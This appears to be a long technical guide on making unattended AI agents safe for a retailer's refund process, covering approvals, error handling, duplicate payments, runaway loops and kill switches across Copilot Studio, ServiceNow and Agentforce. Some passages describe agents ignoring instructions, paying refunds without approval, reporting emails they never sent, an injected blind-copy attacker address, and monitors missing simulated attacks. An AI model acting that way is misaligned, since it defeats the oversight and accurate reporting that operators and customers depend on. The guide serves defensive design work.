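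In an outage, there may be no time for that. Suppose an agent wants to restart a web shop's failed checkout server. The outage costs $100 a minute, a wrong restart would cost $3,000, and there is a 20% chance that restarting is wrong, so the expected cost of restarting is $600. Waiting loses money only if the restart would have worked, so its expected cost is $80 a minute, which reaches $600 after seven and a half minutes. If the engineer on call normally answers within five minutes, the agent should wait for her. If she normally takes half an hour, refusing by default is more dangerous than restarting, and the company should authorize the agent in advance to restart the server.

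A legal deadline makes *D* jump instead of rising gradually. If the retailer must settle the hotel's claim by day 14 or pay a $1,000 penalty, waiting costs little until the deadline passes and the penalty applies. The date is known from the start, so the flow can set its last escalation for day 10. It should also seek a decision before the deadline. An automatic refusal on day 14 may technically be an answer, but it could leave the retailer in breach if the claim was valid.

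It can be hard to say which default is safe. In HiveMQ's example, an agent asks permission to stop a production line after a failed quality check, and doesn't stop it if nobody answers within ten minutes. This fits the general advice to refuse high-impact actions, but the factory then goes on making products that may be faulty. If the fault is dangerous to workers, *D* could be far larger than the cost of an unnecessary stop. HiveMQ advises going ahead without an answer when delay is riskier than the action, and by that test, some factories should set the agent to stop the line if nobody answers.

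### A request sent on Friday evening

In this version of the hotel's $12,000 refund example, the claim is valid. The supervisor leaves at 5 pm on Friday for five weeks, and nobody has updated the flow to account for the absence. The timeline compares a Copilot Studio flow that has no deadline of its own with one that has a three-day deadline, a scheduled reminder and a backup approver.

| When | No deadline set | Three-day deadline and a backup |
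|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6:00 pm | The flow sends the request to the supervisor and tells the agent that approval is pending | The same |
| Friday, 6:02 pm | The two-minute limit passes harmlessly, because the flow has already responded to the agent | The same |
| Monday, 9:00 am | The request is unread | The supervisor gets a reminder, which is also unread |
| Monday, 6:00 pm | The request is unread | The deadline passes, and the timeout branch sends a new request to the finance manager |
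| Tuesday, 9:30 am | The hotel phones, and a clerk can find no decision | The finance manager approves, and the flow rechecks the order and pays |
| Days 28 to 30 | The run fails without paying | The case is closed |
| Monday, day 38 | The supervisor returns and approves the old request, but no flow is waiting, so the hotel still gets nothing | The supervisor may find the old request, but the case shows that the refund is paid |

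The delay costs the retailer $50 a day, which comes to less than $200 by Tuesday morning with the backup and $1,900 by day 38 without one. In the flow without a deadline, the cost keeps rising after day 38 because the supervisor now believes she has dealt with it.

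## Failed actions and handing the case to a person

The hotel may not get its $12,000 refund even if the finance manager approves it promptly. If the payment gateway is down when she approves it, the case ends up without a transaction ID. The case looks much the same if she refuses the refund, or if the agent can't tell whether the claim qualifies and never asks her.

After a refusal, the software should stop and tell the hotel why. After a technical failure, another attempt may work without anyone having to reconsider the claim. If the agent couldn't decide, trying again is pointless because the claim needs a person's judgment.

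Run statuses don't separate these events well. In Copilot Studio, according to Microsoft's *Review agent activity*, a run is "Complete" when its planned steps finish without errors, "Incomplete" when one step fails, and "Failed" only when all of its activities fail. A refused refund will probably appear as "Complete", because the approval flow returned "Rejected" without an error. So will a run in which the agent couldn't decide and wrote a note saying so. A run that looked up the order but failed to pay the refund is "Incomplete", because the lookup worked, so a supervisor who filters for "Failed" could miss every unpaid refund.

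The retailer can avoid this by giving the case an outcome field with separate values for refused, failed and undecided. The flow that handles the approval and the payment should set "refused" and "failed", because it has the approver's answer and the gateway's response and doesn't need a model to interpret them.

### Catching an error in Copilot Studio

According to Microsoft, an unattended agent in Copilot Studio can't continue its session after a failed action or a missing sign-in. If an agent repeatedly fails to call a connector, Microsoft suggests putting the connector in a flow, where the builder can decide what happens after an error.

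If a flow fails without returning a message, the agent may call it again. SharePains (2026) built an agent flow that was certain to fail and found that the agent called it twice, although the action had no retry setting. Once the flow caught its own error and returned a failure message, the agent called it only once. SharePains concluded that the agent retries only when it gets no response. This was one person's test in a chat, but the same behavior could duplicate refunds. If a flow refunds $140 for the kettle and then fails while updating the case, the agent may call it again and refund another $140.

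Microsoft recommends a "try-catch" pattern for errors in flows. Adapted to the refund, it would work like this:

1. The builder puts the payment and the case update in a group of actions called "Try".
2. A second group, "Catch", runs only if "Try" fails or times out.
3. "Catch" finds the action that failed, saves the error and a link to the run on the case, and notifies the person responsible.
4. The flow tells the agent exactly what happened, such as "paid, case not updated".
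5. The flow ends with a "Terminate" action that sets its status to "Failed".

Without step 5, the flow's own history would probably show a success, because the flow handled the error. The flow has to send its response before it terminates, or the agent again gets no answer and may retry. SharePains didn't test this combination, so the builder should test it.

Microsoft also lets builders set a retry policy for a single action. In its example of increasing intervals, the flow retries after one, two and then four minutes, seven minutes in total. But an agent waits only 100 seconds for a flow, according to Microsoft's *Combining Agent Flows with Agents* (other Microsoft pages give two minutes). The agent then receives the error "FlowActionTimedOut", even though the payment may still go through. A flow with long retries should respond early with "payment pending", as the approval flow does.

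Retrying doesn't fix every error. Microsoft's guide describes "FlowActionBadRequest" as the most common runtime error when agents call flows, and it almost always means that the agent's inputs or outputs don't match the flow's. Suppose the analyst adds a "reason" field to the refund flow on Friday and forgets to refresh the tool in the agent. Every refund over the weekend may then fail, however often the agent retries.

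The analyst may also be the only person who can see the failures. The Activity page shows people only their own interactions and the runs that used their credentials. Microsoft automatically emails a flow's owners about problems such as broken connections, but the analyst is the owner here. If the refunds supervisor needs to know about a failure by Monday morning, the builder has to send her a notification from "Catch".

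### Retries and statuses in ServiceNow

By default, ServiceNow agents retry up to three times after an execution failure, a limit set by the system property sn_aia.react_failure_retry_max_limit. Agents in Quick Mode have an equivalent limit, also three, and a separate limit caps consecutive uses of the same tool at seven.

These descriptions don't make clear what counts as a failure, or whether the retry limit applies to one tool call or to the whole run. If the agent can retry a payment three times, it could call the gateway four times. If the gateway pays each time but its replies get lost, the kettle customer would receive $560, unless the gateway recognizes the repeated request. Lowering the limit would reduce this risk but might also stop the agent from retrying harmless order lookups, so it is better to make the payment safe to repeat.

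A limit can also stop an agent halfway through a list. In *agent tool fail due to maximum retries*, Enovella23 described an agent that was creating a record for each requirement on a list. At the ninth requirement, the tool failed because it had exceeded the maximum number of retries. Enovella23 couldn't tell whether the limit belonged to the agent or to the flow action it used, and the post had no replies. The first eight records had presumably been created, so restarting the list might have duplicated them. A nightly refund run could likewise stop after paying eight of ten customers.

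The flow that started the agent can't detect a partly completed run from the agent's status, which is "success" whenever the agent runs. The execution plan record has no state for partial completion either. Rencore, which makes governance software, lists four possible states for the record: cancelled, completed, failed and in progress.

The flow action's expected outputs can give more detail, such as whether the reply went out. But according to ServiceNow, the agent generates these values, so it might report an email that it never sent. For anything involving money, the flow should compare the outputs with the gateway's records or with ServiceNow's list of tool executions. Entries stay in that list for 13 months, so the retailer should copy the important ones to the case if disputes can arise later.

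### Fault paths in Agentforce

In Agentforce, an error can occur in the flow that starts the agent or in a flow that the agent uses as a tool. Builders can handle both with a *fault path*, a branch that runs only if the step it comes from fails. According to Salesforce's *Handle Flow Errors with Fault Paths*, builders can add one to any action step. That probably includes the step that calls an agent.

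Suppose a new refund case starts a flow that calls an agent, and the call fails. If the flow has no fault path, Salesforce reverses the flow's database changes and blocks the change that triggered it, according to Salesforce's *Roll Back Changes After an Error*. A clerk creating the case would see an error message and could try again. If the request came by email, no clerk would be there to retry, so the retailer could lose the case, at least if the call runs in the same transaction that saves it. Salesforce emails an administrator or another chosen recipient about flow errors, but that person may not realize that a customer is waiting.

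With a fault path, the case stays and the flow can respond to the failure. When a session can't start, Salesforce recommends creating a case for a person, sending an alert or storing the event so the software can process it again. The refund case already exists, so the fault path could assign it to the refunds desk.

That fault path probably won't run if the agent starts properly and fails later. Salesforce's *Make Your Flows Agent-Ready* warns that when a tool's flow fails without returning any data, the agent will likely apologize and say something went wrong, or it may present unrelated data. The flow that started the agent would receive this apology as an ordinary response, just as it would an unanswered confirmation question, and might email it to the customer.

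Salesforce's remedy is to add a fault path to the tool's flow as well, save the error message in an output variable, and tell the agent how to use it. For a refund, the message should give the transaction ID before any long explanation, because text variables hold only 255 characters. If a flow tries to return a "Currency" value, the agent can't handle any of the flow's outputs, so a builder who returns the refund amount in that format would lose the error message too.

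When an error sends a flow down a fault path, Salesforce keeps the changes the flow has already made. Salesforce has elements that can reverse them, but only in flows with screens and flows that start from a record change. An agent's tools use another type of flow, so the builder has to choose between leaving out the fault path, which lets Salesforce undo the changes, and including it to give the agent a useful error message.

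For a refund, the message is usually more useful, because Salesforce can reverse only the changes to its own database. Suppose the flow pays the customer, saves the transaction ID on the case and then fails to create a follow-up task. Without a fault path, Salesforce removes the transaction ID but the customer keeps the money. The next person to open the case would think the refund hadn't been paid and might well pay it again.

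Outside programs have a similar problem when they call an agent directly. According to Salesforce, a call that exceeds the 120-second limit returns an HTTP 500 error, a general code for a server failure. The program can't tell from that code whether the agent already paid, so it should check with the gateway before trying again.

### Why a chat handover doesn't work here

When a chat agent can't handle a case, the standard response is to transfer the customer to an employee. In Copilot Studio, the agent sends the conversation to an engagement hub, the software that support staff use for live chats. Microsoft explains that the hub finds an available employee, who gets an alert, reads the history and continues the conversation. The agent also passes on details such as the customer's latest phrases and the topics raised. Salesforce describes a similar transfer for phone calls in Agentforce Voice.

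The kettle customer isn't in a conversation, so if the agent transferred its session on Saturday night, an employee would receive a trigger payload and have nobody to talk to. Without an engagement hub, Copilot Studio's built-in "Escalate" topic by default only shows a message to the user, which would help even less because no user is present.

Microsoft also suggests alternatives for when staff are busy or the office is closed, such as creating a support ticket, switching to email or scheduling a callback. These are closer to what the refund agent needs, but they rely on the user to ask for help and supply the details. An unattended agent has to recognize that it is stuck and fill in the ticket itself.

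### A case with an owner

Suppose the return window is 30 days and the customer writes on day 33. She says she reported the crack by phone on day 28. The agent can find the order but no record of a call, and the refund policy doesn't cover this situation. It should hand over a case that contains:

- the name of the person who now has to decide, and a deadline
- the question, here whether to accept the claim that she phoned in time
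- the original email and photograph, and the order's date and price from the order system
- the actions the agent has completed, such as sending an acknowledgement
- the actions it attempted without a clear result, and those it hasn't started

People tend to forget the last two items, the ones that prevent a second payment. If the agent's payment attempt timed out, the supervisor needs to check the gateway before she pays by hand. The agent also has to stop working on the case once she takes it, or a later retry could pay a claim she has refused.

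Copilot Studio provides the components for such a handover but leaves most of the design to the builder. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent that finds a duplicate account creates a task in Microsoft To Do, with details for someone to investigate. An unattended agent normally uses the analyst's sign-in, so the task may well appear in her personal list. A flow that creates a case in a shared system, with a named owner and due date, would suit refunds better. When a flow calls the agent as one of its steps, the builder can also specify whom the agent should contact if it needs clarification.

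ServiceNow's *Customer Service Management AI agent collection triage cases agentic workflow* describes a ready-made workflow for cases that arrive by email and other offline channels. One agent creates cases, another checks for missing documents, and a "WrapUp" agent posts a summary of the run to the original record's work notes. Staff can read what happened without opening the execution plan, but a model writes the summary, so it shouldn't be the only evidence that a refund went out. ServiceNow includes escalation in the workflow's purpose, but none of the seven agents it lists has escalation as its stated job. The retailer would have to make sure that an unresolved case gets an owner.

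For Agentforce, Salesforce recommends limiting retries and then sending the event, with its full context, to a human review queue. This is good advice, but a group shares the queue, so the retailer still has to decide who takes each case and by when. Cases in this queue can also go unanswered, just as approval requests can.

Atlassian's Request Resolver already works on a Jira work item that staff can open, so it doesn't create a separate case. In both supervised and autonomous mode, it pauses when it has low confidence in a step. According to Atlassian, these can include irreversible steps, such as sending an external email, and steps that need access it doesn't have. A team member deals with the obstacle and selects "Resume plan", and the agent continues. With this feature, the refund agent could continue from the failed email without repeating the payment.

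When the agent pauses, a person still has to find out. In supervised mode, Request Resolver tags a team member in a comment. In autonomous mode, Atlassian tells administrators to add a custom field if they want to track paused items, so a team that skips this step may not notice stalled work. A pause based on confidence is also less dependable than a fixed gate, since an agent can be confident and wrong. Atlassian says autonomous mode isn't suitable for automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people.

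### The refund is paid but the email fails

Suppose the supervisor approves the kettle refund at 9:10 on Monday, the gateway pays $140 and returns a transaction ID, and the flow updates the case. The last step is to send the reply, but the agent can't because the mail server is down.

Copilot Studio would probably mark this run "Incomplete", the same status it would give a run that never made the payment. In ServiceNow, the calling flow could receive "success". A clerk couldn't tell from either status what to do when the customer phones to ask where her money is.

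The agent might report that it has handled the request, and then nobody sends the email. Or the software might start the whole run again and pay twice. Salesforce's refund example prevents this by making the payment an *idempotent action*, which has the same effect whether it runs once or several times for the same request. If the agent repeats the payment for an order, the tool returns the existing transaction ID.

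The order number is enough to recognize a repeated refund request when the order is for one kettle, but not when it is for the hotel's coffee machines. If the retailer refunds five machines and later agrees to refund four more from the same order, the tool could mistake the second request for a repeat, return the old transaction ID and pay nothing. The agent would treat that ID as confirmation and tell the hotel that its money was on the way. Giving each refund request its own ID avoids this, as long as every retry of that request uses the same ID.

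The right recovery for the kettle is to retry only the email. This is easier if payment and email are separate tools, and Salesforce advises giving each action a single responsibility partly for this reason. If the email keeps failing, a clerk should get the case with an entry like this:

| Item | Entry on the case |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Refund paid, reply not sent |
| Approval | Refunds supervisor, Monday 9:10 am, for $140 |
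| Payment | Accepted by the gateway at 9:11 am, with the transaction ID |
| Reply | Three attempts, all failed because the mail server was down |
| Next step | Phone the customer, and do not pay again |
| Owner and deadline | A named clerk, Monday 5 pm |

A single status word can't record all of this. *Autonomous Agents, Testing, and Publishing*, an online lesson on Copilot Studio, proposes five final statuses for a flow that creates a task: "CompletedAutomatically", "Approved", "Rejected", "InvalidInput" and "Failed". The flow may return "CompletedAutomatically" or "Approved" only if the task exists. This list improves on "success" because it separates a refusal from a technical failure, but it has no status for a claim the agent couldn't decide or a refund that went out without its email.

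According to the same lesson, approval authorizes only an attempt. The supervisor's "yes" lets the flow call the gateway, but the payment can still fail if the customer has closed her card account or the gateway's sign-in has expired. In that case, the final status should be "Failed", with the approval recorded separately. Otherwise, a clerk who sees only "Approved" will tell the customer that her money is coming.

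Salesforce distinguishes between a system accepting a request and completing it. An agent that knows only that the gateway accepted a refund request can't say the refund is complete. If the gateway processes refunds later, the email should say that the retailer has submitted the refund, and a later check has to confirm that the money arrived.

If the gateway times out, the retailer won't know whether it paid. The case needs the status "unknown" until a person or a scheduled check looks up the request in the gateway. The lesson suggests instructing the agent to report the returned status exactly, but it is safer for the flow to write the status itself.

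### When a completed step can be reversed

A valid refund should stand even if the email wasn't sent. If the agent had paid the wrong customer, the retailer would want its money back, but not every step can be undone. Salesforce can undo its own database changes only within the current transaction. Staff can correct a case record at any time, but they can't unsend an email and can only send a correction.

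Payments can sometimes be undone. A gateway may be able to cancel a refund that it hasn't processed yet. Once it has, the retailer needs a *compensation action*, a new action that makes up for the effects of an earlier one, such as charging the customer again. That charge may need the customer's consent, and the customer may refuse or have already spent the money.

Salesforce recommends designing compensation actions in advance, as named actions alongside the normal steps, and having the agent use them to reverse or flag partial results. That seems fine for a case record, but a compensation action that takes money from a customer should go through its own approval. Otherwise, an agent that misreads a timeout could reverse a valid refund. The compensation can also fail, so it needs its own entry on the case.

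The builder can make recovery easier by having the flow save a "payment started" note with the request's ID on the case before calling the gateway. If the run then crashes, staff know which payment to look up. In Salesforce, the flow has to save that note in an earlier transaction, because an error in the payment's own transaction could erase it.

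## Duplicate events, runaway loops and stopping an agent

One email about a cracked kettle can start the refund agent more than once. A clerk using the agent in a chat would stop it if they saw it begin the same refund twice. On Saturday night, with no clerk present, each run has its own session and no memory of the others, so two runs can each read a valid request and pay $140.

Event systems often guarantee that each event is delivered at least once, so the same event can arrive twice. In *IMPORTANT BLOCKER*, a post on a Docusign forum, Hamed (2024) reported that each completed signature started a Power Automate flow between 4 and 11 times instead of once. A Docusign employee suggested in reply that duplicate configurations with the same name can cause this. *Multiple Triggers for Single email*, jrhalstead's post on a forum for UiPath, another automation vendor, describes new-email triggers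 that worked for at least a month and then began firing twice, moments apart. If the kettle email started eleven runs, they would cost the retailer $1,540.

One change can also count as two events. Microsoft explains in a support article that a flow that starts when a SharePoint item is created or modified can run several times for the same item, and it suggests a trigger that ignores creation. That would be the wrong fix for a refund agent, which has to start when a new request comes in, so a trigger that fires only on creation would suit it better. Microsoft also mentions runs for rows that nobody had modified, which its explanation doesn't account for.

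### One ID for each refund request

An idempotent payment tool can recognize a repeat only if both runs give it the same ID. When an email triggers the agent, the email's message ID works well because it stays the same if the trigger delivers that email twice. The model shouldn't generate the ID, because it would probably generate a different one in each run.

The retailer could use it like this:

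1. When an email arrives, a flow tries to create a refund request with the email's message ID, in a table that rejects duplicate IDs.
2. If the table already contains the ID, the run ends.
3. Before asking for approval, the flow checks that nobody has decided the request and that no approval is pending. It then marks the request "approval sent".
4. Before paying, the flow checks that the request is approved and unpaid, and marks it "payment started".
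5. The flow sends the same ID to the payment gateway and saves the transaction ID it gets back.

Without the check in step 3, the supervisor could receive two identical requests, mistake the second for a reminder and approve both. The check in step 4 covers repeats that start later, such as a retry after an error or a late answer from a second approver.

The table itself has to reject duplicates, because if the flow only checks for an existing request, two runs that start moments apart can both find none and continue. Steps 3 and 4 need similar protection, so that a run can change the status only if no other run has changed it first.

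The table can also hide a failure. If the first run crashes just after creating the request, the second delivery ends at step 2, although it could have completed the refund. A scheduled check for requests that haven't progressed for an hour would find the stalled request.

Message IDs don't catch the duplicate when a customer writes twice about the same kettle, because each email has its own ID. The flow could look for another recent request on that order and send both to a clerk to compare. It shouldn't reject the second one automatically, since the customer might have a valid claim for other items in the same order.

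### When the agent triggers itself

Suppose the trigger fires whenever a refund case changes. The agent reads the case, looks up the order and adds a note. The note changes the case, so the trigger starts another run, which adds another note. The request ID should prevent a second payment, but the loop continues and the retailer pays for every run.

Email can cause a similar loop. The agent replies to the customer, her out-of-office message arrives in the refunds mailbox, and the agent replies to that. Each automatic reply has a new message ID, so the duplicate check lets it through. One person who answered jrhalstead suggested checking for automatic replies.

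The best place to break the loop is the trigger. The builder can make it fire only when a case has the status "new", and have the flow change the status to "in progress" before it calls the agent. The email trigger should ignore automatic replies. Alternatively, the trigger can ignore any change made by the agent's account, but if the agent uses the analyst's sign-in, the trigger will also ignore the analyst's edits.

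### ServiceNow's recursion check

ServiceNow aborts a run if too many matching runs have happened recently. By default, it allows 5 matching runs in 15 minutes if they update a record, or 50 if they create records. Runs that update a record match if they involve the same record, objective, and agent or workflow. For runs that create records, only the objective and the agent or workflow have to match.

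If each refund run takes 20 seconds and then triggers the next, five runs start within 80 seconds and the sixth aborts. As long as the aborted run doesn't change the case, no seventh run starts. An agent without a request ID would have paid $700 in refunds by then.

A slower loop can run without ever triggering the check. Runs that start three minutes apart never exceed five in 15 minutes, so the agent could update one record 480 times a day. At $140 per update, that comes to $67,200. A fast loop could come close to the same total if something outside it, such as another system that keeps synchronizing the case, restarts it after each pause.

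The check can also stop legitimate work. If the retailer recalls a faulty kettle and 60 customers write within 15 minutes, an agent that creates a record for each could have its last 10 runs blocked, because all the runs may have the same objective. ServiceNow doesn't explain whether it runs the blocked ones later. Putting the customer's name in the objective might avoid this, but the check would be less likely to catch a real loop that creates records.

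### 375 firings before ServiceNow disables a trigger

ServiceNow also uses the name "kill switch" for a separate detector, which identifies triggers that keep firing on the same records. According to ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents*, a record breaches the limit when a trigger fires on it five times in one window, and the window counts as runaway if at least 25 records breach. The default window is one day (1,440 minutes), and the detector looks back over three days (4,320 minutes).

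The detector can disable the trigger only after three runaway days in a row, which means at least 5 × 25 × 3 = 375 firings. If each firing led to a $140 refund, the retailer would have paid at least $52,500 by then.

By default, the detector only sends a warning email for each runaway day. It turns off a trigger on the third such day only if an administrator has switched it to "enforce" mode. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* describe the feature as automatically disabling an agent, so an administrator who reads only those could easily assume that the protection is already on. The warnings go to the people who created the trigger and any associated agents or workflows. At the retailer, that might be only the analyst. The detector runs once a day, so the first email could arrive many hours after the loop starts.

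A loop on a single case never reaches the 25-record threshold. In principle, a trigger could fire 480 times a day on each of 24 records, or 11,520 times in total, without passing either limit. An administrator can lower the threshold to one record, but a case that staff update five times a day might then set off warnings. A shorter window wouldn't speed up the response much, because the detector would still run only once a day.

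ServiceNow bills usage in units called assists, and it built the detector to prevent waste. A separate alert checks for sudden rises in usage every three hours, but by default it requires at least 5,000 assists and a 50% increase. A loop limited to five runs every 15 minutes completes 60 runs in three hours, so each run would have to use more than 83 assists to trigger the alert.

If an administrator turns a disabled trigger back on, the count starts again at day one. The same loop could then run for another three days unless someone has fixed the trigger's condition.

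### Throttling in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio limits an environment with pay-as-you-go billing to 100 generative AI messages a minute and 2,000 an hour. A separate limit of 8,000 messages a minute covers everything sent to an agent, including messages from other software.

Microsoft explains that throttling protects its shared services from excessive traffic, but it does little to protect the retailer's money. If a refund takes five generative AI messages, the hourly quota allows 400 refunds, worth $56,000. The quota also counts messages regardless of content, so it doesn't distinguish 400 customers' cases from one customer's case repeated 400 times.

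All the agents in an environment share this quota, and Microsoft says that once they reach it, further agent messages don't get through. A loop in the refund agent could therefore block an agent that answers staff questions about holidays. A chat user sees an error and can try again later, but a customer who emailed on Saturday night sees nothing, and her request may be lost.

Microsoft recommends queues, trigger filters and retry controls for autonomous agents. The retailer could hold the kettle email in a queue until there is capacity, and release requests at a steady rate. If the queue releases ten $140 refund requests an hour, a loop that has to pass through it can't pay out more than $1,400 an hour.

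### Why a spending limit is a poor safety limit

According to Microsoft's *Manage Copilot Studio credits and capacity*, an administrator can set a monthly credit limit for each Copilot Studio agent. The administrator can also choose a "hard stop", which turns the agent off when it reaches the limit, and get an alert as the agent approaches it.

The limit controls the agent's running costs, which have little to do with how much it pays out in refunds. On pay-as-you-go billing, Microsoft charges one cent per credit. Suppose one refund uses 20 credits, or 20 cents, and the monthly limit is $100. The agent can pay 500 refunds, worth $70,000, before the hard stop. To stop it after ten refunds, the retailer would need a monthly limit of $2, which the agent would probably use up on the first busy day.

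A shortage of credits can also stop an agent that is working properly. Topedia's *Copilot Studio billing and capacity enforcement was activated* (2025) explains that Microsoft disables custom agents when a company has used 125% of its prepaid capacity. Another department's chatbot could use most of those credits and cause the refund agent to be disabled. Conversations already in progress continue, so the shutdown wouldn't necessarily interrupt a run that had started paying a refund.

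Agent flows also need credits. According to a Microsoft notice republished in PUPUWEB's *MC1222948 Microsoft Copilot Studio*, new flow runs don't start if the environment doesn't have enough. If one flow handles both the approval and the refund, the refund isn't paid. If the agent has its own payment tool and uses the flow only to ask for approval, the model might work around the failed request and pay the refund without approval.

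Spending alerts are still useful because a sudden rise in cost may be the first sign of a loop, but they can't replace a cap on total refunds.

### Loops in Agentforce

Salesforce doesn't seem to document a limit on how often one record can start an Agentforce agent, or a feature like ServiceNow's runaway-trigger detector. The builder can add a limit in the flow that calls the agent. For example, the flow could keep a count of runs on the case and send the case to a clerk after three. Updating the count mustn't start the flow again.

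MuleSoft, Salesforce's integration company, sells a more general control. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes one policy that monitors an agent's traffic and flags risky behaviour for review, and another that blocks a flagged agent's access. Both work only on gateways that the customer runs itself. They presumably wouldn't cover an Agentforce agent whose traffic doesn't pass through such a gateway, so the retailer shouldn't rely on them for the kettle refund without testing them first.

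### Stopping a run, a trigger or an agent

If someone at the retailer discovers a loop on Sunday morning, it's better to disable the trigger first and then cancel the remaining runs. If they only cancel the run on the screen, the next event will start another, and a run that had already changed the case may have started another before it was cancelled.

In ServiceNow, if staff can't cancel a stuck run from its card on the record, an administrator can cancel its execution plan or end the underlying system job. Deactivating the trigger stops it from starting new runs, but a flow or another trigger can still call the agent. Turning off the agent's Status setting blocks new runs from any source.

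In Copilot Studio, an owner can turn off the Power Automate flow behind an older trigger. An administrator can turn off the whole agent or block event triggers throughout an environment, but blocking triggers would also affect other teams' agents.

| What someone stops | New runs | Runs in progress | Approvals waiting in a separate flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | The next event can start another | That run ends, and others continue | Stay open |
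| The trigger | Other triggers, flows and users can still start the agent | Continue | Stay open |
| The agent | Don't start | May continue | Stay open |
| The agent's access | May start, but fail when they need access | Fail once their access ends | Stay open, and the flow can still pay if it has its own sign-in |

Removing an agent's access doesn't always take effect immediately. Many systems give software a token, a temporary pass that it shows with each request. Okta, which manages company sign-ins, says that disabling an agent stops it from getting new tokens, but its existing tokens work until they expire or an administrator revokes them. If the refund agent's token has an hour left and each run takes 20 seconds, a runaway loop could issue another 180 refunds, worth $25,200.

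### ServiceNow's other kill switch

ServiceNow demonstrated a broader kill switch at its conference in May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, reported that it revoked an agent's permissions, traced its past actions and created a security incident. TechTarget's *ServiceNow reintroduces itself as an AI 'security company'* gave August as the expected release date and said the feature could disable an agent and its tools automatically or after a person approved. In June, customers still had to stop agents with the separate controls for runs, triggers and agents.

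ServiceNow has since released the kill switch in Zurich Patch 11, according to its *AI Control Tower release notes*. AI Control Tower is the product that companies use to oversee their AI systems. With the kill switch, an administrator can deactivate and reinstate ServiceNow agents and agents on Amazon's Bedrock and AgentCore, with limited support for Google's Vertex AI. It can also revoke an agent's session tokens through Okta.

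The release notes don't list Copilot Studio or Agentforce among the platforms where the kill switch works. AI Control Tower can discover Copilot Studio agents and has a connector for Salesforce, so a retailer may see its refund agent in the inventory and wrongly assume it can stop the agent from there.

A kill switch also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Okta's is entirely manual, so on Saturday night it does nothing until an administrator activates it. Automatic monitoring can help, but it can miss a lot. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic tested its monitoring 10 times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed for the test. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all 10 trials and caught only 8 every time. A payment loop should be much easier to catch, because software only has to count refunds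 and alert whoever is on call.

### What remains after the agent stops

Suppose an administrator turns off the Copilot Studio refund agent on Sunday while 12 approval requests are waiting. The approval flows run separately, so on Monday the supervisor can still approve all 12 and the flows will pay the refunds. Each flow then tries to start the agent so that it can write to the customer, but this fails because the agent is off. An approval orchestration in Salesforce would probably also continue after someone deactivates the agent.

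Staff can cancel the pending requests one at a time, but they can easily miss one. A better precaution is a "refunds paused" setting that every payment flow checks immediately before it calls the gateway. Anyone on call could then stop the payments without knowing which agents, triggers or approvals are involved.

In ServiceNow's supervised mode, the run itself waits for the answer, so if someone disables only the trigger, the support user may still be able to approve the waiting run. Cancelling the run should also end the request, though a test should confirm that the request disappears from the support user's panel. An ordinary ServiceNow approval is its own record, so someone has to cancel it separately.

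None of these controls recovers money the agent has already paid. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* distinguishes isolation, which cuts off an agent's access, from rollback, which undoes its actions. Rollback may restore a case record, but it won't reverse a refund that has reached the customer's bank.

Staff also have to check every run they cancelled partway through. The gateway may have accepted a payment just before the run ended, leaving a case without a transaction ID. Staff should compare the gateway's payments for the whole period with the refund requests, looking for requests with two payments and payments with no request.

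The retailer will probably handle urgent refunds by hand while the agent is off. Clerks should record each one under the original request's ID. Otherwise, the agent may pay those customers again when it is turned back on and someone resends the missed emails.

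## Limits set in advance that need no answer

The refunds supervisor can't approve anything while she is asleep, but on Friday she can decide which refunds the agent may pay on Saturday. She and the builder go through every action the agent might take and sort each one into a group:

- Actions that run without asking, such as looking up an order or paying a small refund.
- Actions that the agent may only prepare, such as an unusual reply that it saves as a draft.
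- Actions that the agent can't perform at all, such as changing a customer's bank details.

Large refunds still go to her for approval, but most of the night's work no longer depends on anyone replying.

### Instructions, conditions and missing permissions

The builder could write "never refund more than $500" in the agent's instructions, but the model may ignore that just as it may ignore an instruction to ask for approval. Similarly, Shrivastava (2026) writes in *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* that a builder can tell a model to verify a customer before sharing order details but can't guarantee that it always will. Salesforce writes that an agent follows such instructions 95% of the time and calls a 5% failure rate a dealbreaker for order returns. The 95% figure reads more like an illustration than a measurement, but if it held for the retailer, about two refunds in every 40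 would break the rule.

A condition in a flow compares the amount with 500 every time, and the wording of the email can't change that comparison, though the result can still be wrong if the condition receives the wrong amount. A missing permission doesn't depend on the amount. If neither the agent's account nor any of its tools can change bank details, the agent can't change them, however it interprets the email.

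Vendors' advice sometimes doesn't distinguish between limits written in an agent's instructions and limits the system enforces. Microsoft tells builders of autonomous agents to program strict limits, such as "only send an email after checking a knowledge source". If the builder only puts this limit in the agent's instructions, the model can still send the email first. To enforce it, the builder has to put the search and the email in one flow that sends the email only if the search found something. For any limit, it helps to ask what would happen if the model tried the forbidden action.

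### Narrow triggers, short tool lists and fixed inputs

Microsoft suggests checking the sender or looking for specific keywords before an email starts an agent. The agent then can't mishandle the emails that are filtered out. Customers seeking refunds write from all sorts of addresses, so the retailer can't keep a list of approved senders, but a flow can check the address against the one on the order. Keywords are less reliable, because a filter for "refund" would miss a customer who writes that her kettle is cracked and she wants her money back. Emails that fail the filter should therefore go to a clerk.

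ServiceNow's default of 10 records per scheduled run also works as a limit. With a $500 maximum per refund, one run can pay at most $5,000. If the builder schedules the run every hour, though, the maximum is $120,000 a day.

Microsoft recommends having an agent call fewer than 15 actions in a row, because longer sequences can be unreliable. Safety depends more on what each tool can do than on the number of calls. A tool that can only reply to the customer who wrote in is much safer than one that can email any address.

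A builder can narrow a broad tool by fixing some of its inputs so that the model can't change them. In one of Microsoft's training labs, the builder fixes the site, library, file and table, so the model can't choose which spreadsheet to use. Fixing the blind-copy field as blank would likewise stop an attack that Microsoft uses as an example for security developers, in which an agent is about to email a customer with "hacker@evil.com" in that field.

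### Drafts instead of sent messages

A refund confirmation hardly needs a model, because the flow can send a standard email with the amount and transaction ID. A model is more useful for explaining why the retailer is refusing a claim or offering $70 instead of $140, but a mistake in that kind of reply is harder to take back. The agent can save the reply as a draft for a clerk to correct and send.

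Telling an agent to save its text as a draft works as a limit only if the agent has no tool that can send text it wrote. Otherwise, the model may ignore the instruction and send the text.

A draft also lets the run finish, whereas an approval request may keep it open. But saving a draft doesn't notify anybody. If it sits in the refunds mailbox until Thursday, the customer has heard nothing for five days, so the flow should assign the case an owner and a deadline.

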